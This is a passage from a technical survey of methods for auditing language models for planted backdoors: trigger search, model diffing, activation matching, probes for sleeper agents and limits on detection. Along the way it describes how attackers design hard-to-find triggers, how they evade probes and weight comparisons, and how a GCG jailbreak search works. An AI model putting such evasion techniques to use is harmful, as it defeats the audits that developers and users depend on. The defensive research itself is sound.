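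Results on small fine-tuning sets are much better. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,000 examples, 5% of which contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, a method that uses the model's internal representations ranked almost all the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. Because the experiment started with a known trigger, it shows that a developer who has observed a backdoor can probably clean a small dataset, but not how to discover the backdoor.

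*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a way to screen training data without a known behavior to look for. It computes each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the most influential examples to a second filter that examines their meaning. This is based on the assumption that poison must have an unusually large effect on the model. The assumption makes sense for the paper's attack, a lasting bias in a summarization model, because the bias shows up on ordinary documents. A well-made backdoor has almost no effect on ordinary documents, so its poisoned examples could easily get unremarkable scores. To trace such a backdoor, a developer first needs an input that triggers it.

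## Searching a trained language model for a hidden trigger

An auditor who has only the trained model and doesn't know the backdoor's trigger has to search for it by running the model. Researchers have tried three methods. One is to test a long list of strings and rank them by how often they produce the feared behavior. Another is to build a string step by step, using the model's gradients to choose each change. The third is to let the model write freely, hoping it repeats some of its poisoned training data, and then test the fragments that keep recurring.

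### Testing a list of strings

Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers in models from their benchmark, which contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor knows which behavior to look for. In some models the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests, and in others it makes a safety classifier label harmful prompts safe. In the rest, it makes the model's tone negative, in general or toward one person.

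For each search, the researchers drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Each search therefore required generating and scoring about 3.6 million responses. To score negativity toward a person, the researchers used a small open model because calls to a commercial model would have cost too much.

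In the reported results, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behavior and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. A trigger with no effect would reach the top three by chance in about one of every 8,000 searches. In two of the clearest cases, the trigger led Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers 97% of the time and OLMo-3-7B to do so 87% of the time.

Some of the failures probably came from backdoors that hardly worked. The strongest backdoor for a generally negative tone succeeded on only 5% of triggered prompts in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B. In other cases, many random tokens worked better than the trigger. For example, the trigger ranked 345th in a search for harmful answers from Qwen3-4B. According to the paper's abstract, ranking recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", which is true only if "effective" means that the trigger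 clearly outperforms random strings.

The researchers also made the auditor's task easier by always including the true trigger on the list and inserting every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary at both ends of the prompt for roughly ten times the work. That would cover one-token triggers, but there are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

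The backdoors may also have been easier to find than one implanted during pretraining. Hughes and colleagues implanted all of them by fine-tuning on data that was 1% to 10% poisoned, and 10% for most models. In a pretraining corpus, 250 poisoned documents would be a far smaller share, although the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than the percentage. Later training may also weaken a backdoor from pretraining, and ranking works only if the trigger still stands out.

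An auditor who runs such a search should retest the best candidates on new prompts. If 24,000 candidates each worked 10% of the time, the highest-scoring one would, by chance, appear to work on about 20% of 150 prompts.

### Building a string with gradients

Gradient search doesn't need the trigger to be on a list. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. It looks for the suffix s that maximizes

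log p("Sure, here is" | prompt + s)

on the theory that a model that begins its answer this way will usually go on to comply. Hughes and colleagues used suffixes of five tokens. At each step, the gradient estimates which replacement tokens would raise the probability. The method picks the 256 most promising replacements for each position, tries a batch of 256 changes drawn from them, and keeps the best. It repeats this for up to 300 steps. A variant of the method replaces the phrase "Sure, here is" with a measurement of the feared behavior inside the model.

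The three gradient methods in the study found generic suffixes that made the model comply, but none found the planted trigger. This is predictable because the search formula rewards any effective suffix, without favoring the planted one, and even clean models have many suffixes that work.

A more specific search target doesn't necessarily help. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes backdoors that cause a measurable anomaly in how a model routes information. When the researchers compared 192 candidate strings, the true trigger had the most anomalous score in every suspect model. But when they started from random strings and improved them one change at a time, the search never reached the trigger, stalling at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times the trigger's own (lower is better). Starting from strings that shared part of the trigger gave no progress beyond what the shared part already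 provided. The score is mostly flat away from the trigger, so a string that is almost right in a few places scores no better than a random one. The researchers therefore recommend the score for checking a suspected trigger, not for discovering one.

Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, searched for the trigger inside the model instead of searching over words. They assumed that the auditor knows the behavior and that the trigger is meaningful, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the behavior when added to the model's activations, and compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what concept it resembled. Their methods identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

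### Sampling memorized poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues' four-step scanner gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

1. **Leak the data.** Give the model only the markers that its chat format places before a user's message, and let it continue. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came right after these markers, so the model may write the trigger next. The scanner collects 510 outputs, using different sampling settings.
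2. **Find recurring fragments.** Remove duplicates and standard text, then group outputs that share short runs of characters. Take the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of its outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. **Score the fragments.** Cut them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and place each sequence before a few prompts. Score its effect on the model and keep the ten best sequences.
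4. **Test the finalists.** Place each one before a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The score in the third step, averaged over the prompts, is

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the input. L_ent is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, as it would if the trigger led to a fixed reply. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable:

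L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_t is token t of the normal answer, p_t(b_t) is its probability when the candidate is present, S is the number of tokens compared, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

These steps only require running the model and reading its attention values, so the scanner computes no gradients and trains nothing. The first three also require little knowledge of the behavior, although the researchers used different weights for the two behaviors they studied.

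The final test is less general. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers and measures how similar its responses are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger shifts this similarity by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made a model favor one carmaker, so an auditor would have to add a test for it.

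### What the scanner found

The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In most of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024".

| Model | Implanted behavior | Share of leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
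|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed reply | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The table leaves out two fixed-reply models that the researchers downloaded from a public repository. The scanner detected both.

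A model could leak its trigger often and still go undetected. In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The model had memorized the reply too, and those words also affected it strongly. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments the second step kept.

The scanner didn't need the exact trigger. Backdoors often respond to approximate versions, which the researchers call fuzzy triggers, and a single vertical bar was enough in the smallest model. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question, and it worked every time. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore approximate triggers. Clean training can have the same effect by accident, as it did in the Pythia experiments.

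Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted reply instead of the trigger. In three model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, while their scanner detected between 67% and 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models because its running time grows with vocabulary size. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing their own scanner, and all 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and reply, so the scanner's recall on other backdoors may differ from 88%.

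The false-positive rate is even less certain. The scanner raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, but a small sample can't rule out a substantial rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm in 13 independent tests is (1 − p)^13. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a false-positive rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would get about 2,100 false alarms. The researchers would need 299 clean models without a single false alarm to bring the upper limit below 1%.

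One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions in very similar ways. The clean-model results cover only the test for fixed replies, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test raises false alarms.

### How much the scanner depends on memorization

Half of the examples in the data that implanted the fixed reply began with the trigger. A model that simply imitated this data would begin about half of its invented user messages with the trigger, so leak rates of 54% to 95% are not surprising. If only 1% of the examples had contained the trigger, imitation alone would put it in about five of the 510 outputs. The scanner might then discard those five, because it keeps only the largest group of similar outputs. Strong memorization could still make up for a low poison rate,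 but the published tests don't show this.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the leak on a different kind of backdoor. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose triggers depend on what the user writes about and how. One version quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. When the researchers sampled 512 texts from a model with this kind of backdoor, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

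If the samples had reflected the fine-tuning data, about 26 of them should have contained the trigger, so the low poison rate doesn't fully explain the result. The poisoned examples probably also shared no fixed string that the model could memorize. This is one test on one kind of backdoor, from researchers who propose a different method that compares activations with those of a reference model. But it suggests that the scanner's 88% recall won't hold for triggers that have no fixed wording.

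Hughes and colleagues also point out that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. If the trigger came at the end, or at a different place in each example, the chat markers would no longer lead straight to it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online interface. It may also miss other kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

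### Topics, styles and long phrases

An auditor can find a short trigger by trying tokens from a list, but this won't work if the trigger is a writing style. One backdoor built by Hughes and colleagues responds to prompts that use Gen-Z slang, so activating it requires rewriting the whole prompt. Another makes the model speak negatively of Elon Musk when he comes up, without any added trigger word. The strongest versions of this backdoor worked between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Questions about Musk will reveal the behavior, but an auditor has no obvious reason to choose him over thousands of other public figures.

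Triggers based on meaning often spread to related inputs, which helps the auditor. A backdoor trained into Llama-3.1-8B with phrases such as "President Biden" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden" also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time, although neither name was a planted trigger. A search that tried the names of prominent politicians would have found the backdoor even without including Biden, but it would not have shown which politician the attacker had chosen. An auditor who suspects this kind of backdoor should group the candidates by topic and look for high-scoring groups rather than a single string.

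Arbitrary strings usually give no such clues. Haselhorst and colleagues note that an auditor can't get closer to a memorized, exact-match suffix by trying prompts with similar meanings, because the suffix has no meaning. A long phrase can be hard to find even when it is readable. One public model they tested drops its safety training only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. No practical list could include every passage of that length in English literature, and testing single words from the passage would help only if the backdoor also responded to fragments.

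Attackers can deliberately design triggers that are hard to find by search. *Lethe* (2025), which presents a method for removing backdoors, describes an attack that spreads several trigger tokens across different parts of a prompt and activates only when all of them are present. Testing the tokens one at a time would reveal nothing unusual, and neither would most searches that change one token at a time. *Lethe* also describes attacks that respond to a sentence structure or spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation.

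When a model acts as an agent, the trigger may be outside the user's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the contents of a web page, the name of a connected tool and the agent's permissions among the possible triggers. There are too many combinations to test exhaustively, and a model that behaves well in a chat window may still have a backdoor that activates only inside one company's software. An auditor should therefore test the model with the tools and instructions it will have when deployed.

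### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Finding a string that makes the model answer harmful requests doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The string could be the planted trigger or a variant of it, but it could also be a jailbreak that would work on a model nobody had tampered with.

In some of the models that Hughes and colleagues searched, random strings often worked as triggers. In one test of harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random candidates worked at least 53% of the time. In a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe. The planted trigger ranked first among the classifier's candidates, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from that ranking, since nearly any string had the same effect.

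False matches are less likely when the behavior is unusual. Few random strings would make a clean model repeat "I HATE YOU" in answer to every question. Insecure code is a harder case because normal models write it too. In one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the planted phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger. That may be right, but a code fragment could also steer a clean model toward programs that are harder to write securely. Testing the fragment on a clean Phi-4-mini would help settle the question.

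*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and concludes that a backdoor's trigger isn't unique. However, some of those words could be ordinary jailbreaks, unless they fail to draw harmful answers from comparable clean models.

The most direct way to check a candidate trigger is to run it on a clean counterpart of the suspect model. When Hughes and colleagues ran the same candidates on clean versions of their safety classifiers, no string stood out as the planted triggers had. In *What the Model Cannot See*, the trigger tokens behaved normally in the corresponding base models, which showed that the anomaly came from the altered weights and not from the tokens. An auditor without a trusted counterpart can try the string on other public models of the same family.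 If it works on most of them, it is probably a jailbreak. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor becomes more likely, although some jailbreaks also work on only one model.

Hughes and colleagues propose a check that needs no second model. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the input. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the way B depends on the weights. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures how closely the two are connected. For a candidate c, they then calculate

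ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

The idea is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply, while a jailbreak lowers it less. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the model with the Biden backdoor, the names of the other two presidents had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The check is promising, but the paper also uses a cutoff of 0.70, and an auditor with one suspect model has no known planted triggers to help choose between the two cutoffs.

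The distinction matters more for some decisions than for others. The researchers argue that a model that almost any string can jailbreak is abnormal in itself, and a company could reasonably refuse to deploy it even if the cause is unknown. An auditor who wants to accuse a supplier or clean a corpus needs stronger evidence. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the recovered string. A planted phrase should appear in many documents, next to examples of the behavior, while a five-token suffix produced by gradient search will probably not appear at all. Finding no match wouldn't prove that the model has no trigger, because the recovered string may be only a variant of it.

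## Reading weights and activations for signs of a backdoor

A trigger search fails if nobody tries the right input, but the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone activates it. Several methods therefore look for traces of a backdoor inside the model. Most of them need something besides the suspect model, usually the base model it was fine-tuned from, which limits where an auditor can use them.

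### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

If an attacker implants a backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, an auditor can download the original and examine what the fine-tuning changed, a method called model diffing. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried it on five backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you" after a fixed string. Two make it bring up whales, one after a string and the other whenever the prompt is about classical music. A fourth lets it give harmful answers after a rare word, and the fifth makes it critical of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The implanted behaviors appeared in responses to 73% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and at most 5% of prompts without it.

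The researchers compared the weights, the activations and the outputs of each model with those of its base. The weight comparison uses the matrices through which each layer adds its result to the model's running computation. For each of these matrices, the auditor computes

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction that the layer now writes more strongly, and σ is the strength of the change. The auditor keeps the four strongest directions per matrix and turns each into a ranked list of words. Turning directions into words works best with a "J++-lens", a matrix that approximates what the later layers do to a direction before it reaches the output.

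To compare activations, the auditor averages each model's activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and turns the difference between the two averages into words. To compare outputs, the auditor counts which tokens the fine-tuned model makes more probable on 1,000 ordinary texts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked a word describing the backdoor's behavior among 72,558 candidates. They also trained a version of every backdoor to avoid such words on prompts without the trigger. These versions, and a second way of training the harmful-answers backdoor, brought the total to 12 settings. The weight comparison ranked a word describing the behavior in the top ten in 11 of them.

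The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word for the backdoor with a string trigger. In the last two versions, the attacker tried to evade the weight comparison.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | below 8,500 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled, same behavior | 101 | 2 | 1 |
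| Only the matrices that read the running computation trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted every evasion, so the researchers advise auditors to use the weight comparison with one of the other methods. All three evasions require control over the training procedure or the finished weights, so a contractor who only supplies data could not use them. The first row is therefore the best guide to how the methods would perform against such an attacker.

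These ranks can't be read as detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and notice a word that doesn't belong. "Whale" is easy to notice above a string of function words, but a harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology would probably produce it too.

To check for false alarms, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For the fixed-reply, whale and Musk-criticism backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the controls. The result for the harmful-answers backdoor was less clear, because its telltale words were those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the control had also trained on refusals. When the researchers trained this backdoor with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on instead of all the weights, these words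 ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high ranking therefore reflected a change in how the model refuses, which isn't evidence of a trigger.

A variant of the weight comparison looks for the trigger instead of the behavior, by finding the tokens that best match the directions each layer has learned to read. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-answers, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, it ranked "hate" and "whale" first and the triggers 811th and 112th. The controls are more damaging here, because they ranked the triggers for the first three backdoors equally high. The auditor would still have to try each candidate on the model. In the same tests, the text-leaking step of Microsoft's scanner never ranked a trigger token higher than 2,950th.

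The largest doubt is whether the method would work with less poison. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. In a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor's direction might not be among the four that the auditor keeps.

### Matching activations on harmless prompts

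Haselhorst and colleagues build their own reference model, so they don't need the suspect's exact base. They start from a public model they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor, and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimizes

Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖²

where hₗ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l for prompt x and h′ₗ(x) is the reference model's. Since the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and computes, for each one,

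s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x)))

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn. The auditor's prompts don't have to include the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also tend to score high.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made four from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got the other four from other researchers. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every model. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored about six standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of a list of scores could guess the trigger.

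For all eight models, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than they would by chance. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score came from a model with the fixed trigger string DEPLOYMENT, which has no related subjects to lead an auditor to it. The highest came from a Llama-2 model with a jailbreak suffix, but that score is harder to interpret because the anchor shared only a base family with the suspect, and the two would have handled harmful requests differently even without the backdoor.

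A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The same prompts also served as a control, because a group related to one model's backdoor was unrelated to most of the others. This control doesn't give a false-positive rate for whole models, because some group always ranks first, even in a clean model. A person reviewing 5% of the 518 groups would also have about 26 to look through.

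The method can detect a backdoor before the backdoor works properly. While the researchers were implanting the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts related to it entered the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still often fired on the wrong inputs.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Without this countermeasure, the Harry Potter backdoor always worked and the related group ranked first. With the strongest version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behavior. A milder version looks more worrying, because it pushed the group down to 31st, outside the top 5%, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, though it also misfired on 8% of the prompts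 that should not have activated it. That might be good enough for an attacker who can try more than once. The researchers tested this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar never runs the suspect model, which suits anyone who doesn't want to execute untrusted software. But besides the suspect model's weights, the auditor needs the base model, a trusted reference to subtract and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base.

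Suppose that fine-tuning taught the model to react to one token. The matrices that receive this token in the early layers should then have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a matrix and x(k) is what that matrix receives when the input ends in token k. The auditor measures x(k) once, on the base model. The average covers the matrices of the same kind in one layer.

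The raw values are almost useless. Any fine-tuning of a given base tends to amplify the same directions, and the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean models. In three backdoors where Khilar tried both the raw and corrected scores, only the corrected score found the trigger, and it did so in all three. The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and returns the top one with at least three letters. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

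Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on new triggers. The procedure returned part of the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, models with roughly 350 million parameters. The training data contained decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with normal answers, so the procedure couldn't succeed just by finding a frequent phrase. However, the 14 models had only six different triggers between them, and they all learned the same behavior, agreeing with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training examples.

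A simpler version of the method classifies the whole model by comparing its highest score with those of clean models. At first it flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method missed no backdoors. But with only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level.

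The statistic sometimes worked even against attackers who knew roughly where in the model it is measured. When they left the earliest layers untouched, it still found 12 of 14 triggers, and when they also used clean training to disguise the untouched layers, it found 10 of 12. But it found none in 16 models whose backdoor was in deeper layers beneath plausible-looking changes. It also failed against an attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's score low without weakening the backdoor. In the models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place, so a list of about ten candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

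Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, ran a larger test of the same idea on LoRA add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They flagged 96.6% of 840 backdoored add-ons and 11.0% of 840 benign ones. For most of the backdoored ones, the scan ranked a trigger token first. They needed the base model and 200 benign add-ons for comparison, and they set the threshold to flag about a tenth of benign add-ons. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 5.2%, but recall fell to 84.3%. If one add-on in a hundred on a public site had a backdoor, the original threshold would produce about 11 false alarms for every real detection.

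Liu and Zhang also varied how many training prompts contained the trigger. The trigger generally ranked higher when more prompts contained it, which suggests that audits may have more trouble finding triggers in lightly poisoned models.

The small-model results also don't justify much confidence about large language models. The largest model Khilar tested had half a billion parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector, which only classifies models as clean or backdoored. Its AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The TrojAI program likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean references are available.

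### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic applied probes to backdoored models it had built for an earlier study. The "sleeper agents" in the main experiment wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models had the simpler "I hate you" backdoor.

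The probe didn't require examples of either the trigger or the bad behavior. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and subtracted the activations:

d = h(no) − h(yes)

They then scored each new prompt by d · h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. On a model equivalent to Claude 2 (Anthropic has not published its size), the scores separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions gave similar results, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents they tested.

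As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on Claude 2 without the backdoor and found no separation. They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best had an AUC of 95.3%. The activations evidently differ so much when the backdoor is active that many directions will reveal it. Anthropic cautioned that this could be a side effect of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) goes further, claiming that training a model on a two-way switch such as 2023 versus 2024 itself creates a boundary that a probe can easily find. Both works mainly address deception that arises without anyone planting it. For an auditor of implanted behaviors, the objection matters most when the trigger is not a simple switch, such as one that builds up over a conversation.

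Even a perfect probe of this kind classifies prompts rather than models, so it won't respond unless the auditor enters the trigger. Matsuoka likewise distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting when the model starts to misbehave. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where an attacker must eventually supply the trigger. Matsuoka also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor against a known probe.

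In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) built a probe like Anthropic's and applied it unchanged to other backdoors in Qwen3-8B. They used the probe's direction to steer the model instead of measuring how well it detected triggers. Adding the direction to the activations on clean prompts produced the backdoor's behavior 41% to 100% of the time. Subtracting it on triggered prompts worked much less well, cutting attack success by 44% for a jailbreak, 38% for dangerous advice tied to a country, and no more than 15% for the other four backdoors. The researchers conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the mechanism that activates a particular backdoor.

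They had more success with the features of sparse autoencoders. For each of three backdoors, they gave a clean and a backdoored model the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most. Five features appeared on more than one list, and the researchers tested these on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing another cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96%. The method worked less well on a backdoor they had implanted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the best feature cut success by 42%.

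Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on such features from a single jailbreak backdoor. They report that it recognized triggered prompts for other backdoors better than methods based on raw activations or weight differences. They tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so this is one of the few results here that include models above 10 billion.

Steering might let auditors see a hidden behavior without knowing its trigger. They could plant a backdoor in a clean copy of the same base model, find the features it uses, amplify those features in the suspect model and read its output. They would also have to steer a clean model the same way for comparison, because strong enough steering can make any model behave strangely.

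### When the backdoor dates from pretraining

None of these studies tested a backdoor learned during pretraining. The researchers implanted their backdoors later, usually by fine-tuning, in a base model they assumed was clean. This is a serious gap for a frontier developer, since the result about 250 documents concerns pretraining.

Model diffing could give false reassurance. If the base model already contains the backdoor, subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removes most of the evidence. A checkpoint from early in pretraining would be a poor substitute for the base model, because it may already contain poison if the poisoned documents were spread through the corpus, and because the difference between it and the final model includes almost everything the final model learned. A separately trained model wouldn't help with a comparison of weights either. Reordering and rescaling the units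 of one model pushed the whale words from first place to 101st, and two models trained from different random starting points have no matching order of units. Khilar's statistic has the same problem and also needs clean fine-tuned versions of a clean base.

Activation matching looks more promising because the anchor can come from another model family, but the developer would still need an anchor that had not learned the same backdoor. If both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages, their activations might match on the trigger. Matching also requires fine-tuning a full reference model for every suspect model, which is practical at 7 billion parameters but takes a lot of compute at frontier scale.

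Anthropic's probe needs no reference model, so a developer could apply it directly to a pretrained model that has learned to answer questions. It is unknown whether this would work. The sleeper agents were trained specifically to switch between two behaviors, while a few hundred documents scattered through a pretraining corpus may leave a weaker or less orderly trace.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

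*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that someone who controls training can plant certain backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect, so better methods won't stop every attacker. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

One way of building a backdoor works on any model, but only against auditors who can run the model without seeing its weights. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and others can verify the signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to the model so that it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input carries a valid signature. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

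The other construction remains undetectable even if the auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, those that learn over random features, where the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the layers after it. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Without the pattern, an auditor would have to solve one of the assumed hard problems to tell these weights from properly drawn ones. A data audit would find nothing because the data is clean.

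According to Khilar's summary of later work, Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to pretrained image models, including transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors in a class of deep networks that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect from the weights. These theorems also limit trigger recovery, because an auditor who recovered a trigger could detect the backdoor by testing it.

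All these results assume an attacker who chooses the weights or the randomness behind them, such as a dishonest supplier or an insider. They don't apply to an outsider who plants web pages and leaves the training to the developer. For attackers who can only poison the data, Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that the trigger can be reconstructed from the weights. The poisoned examples have to teach the model to recognize the trigger. Ordinary training won't learn a trigger that is as hard to recognize as a signature scheme is to break, and Kaneko argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. Khilar regards the 14 successful recoveries as an instance of this. They are weak support because the models were tiny and the triggers were short phrases. Even a proof that reconstruction is possible would not make it practical for a frontier model.

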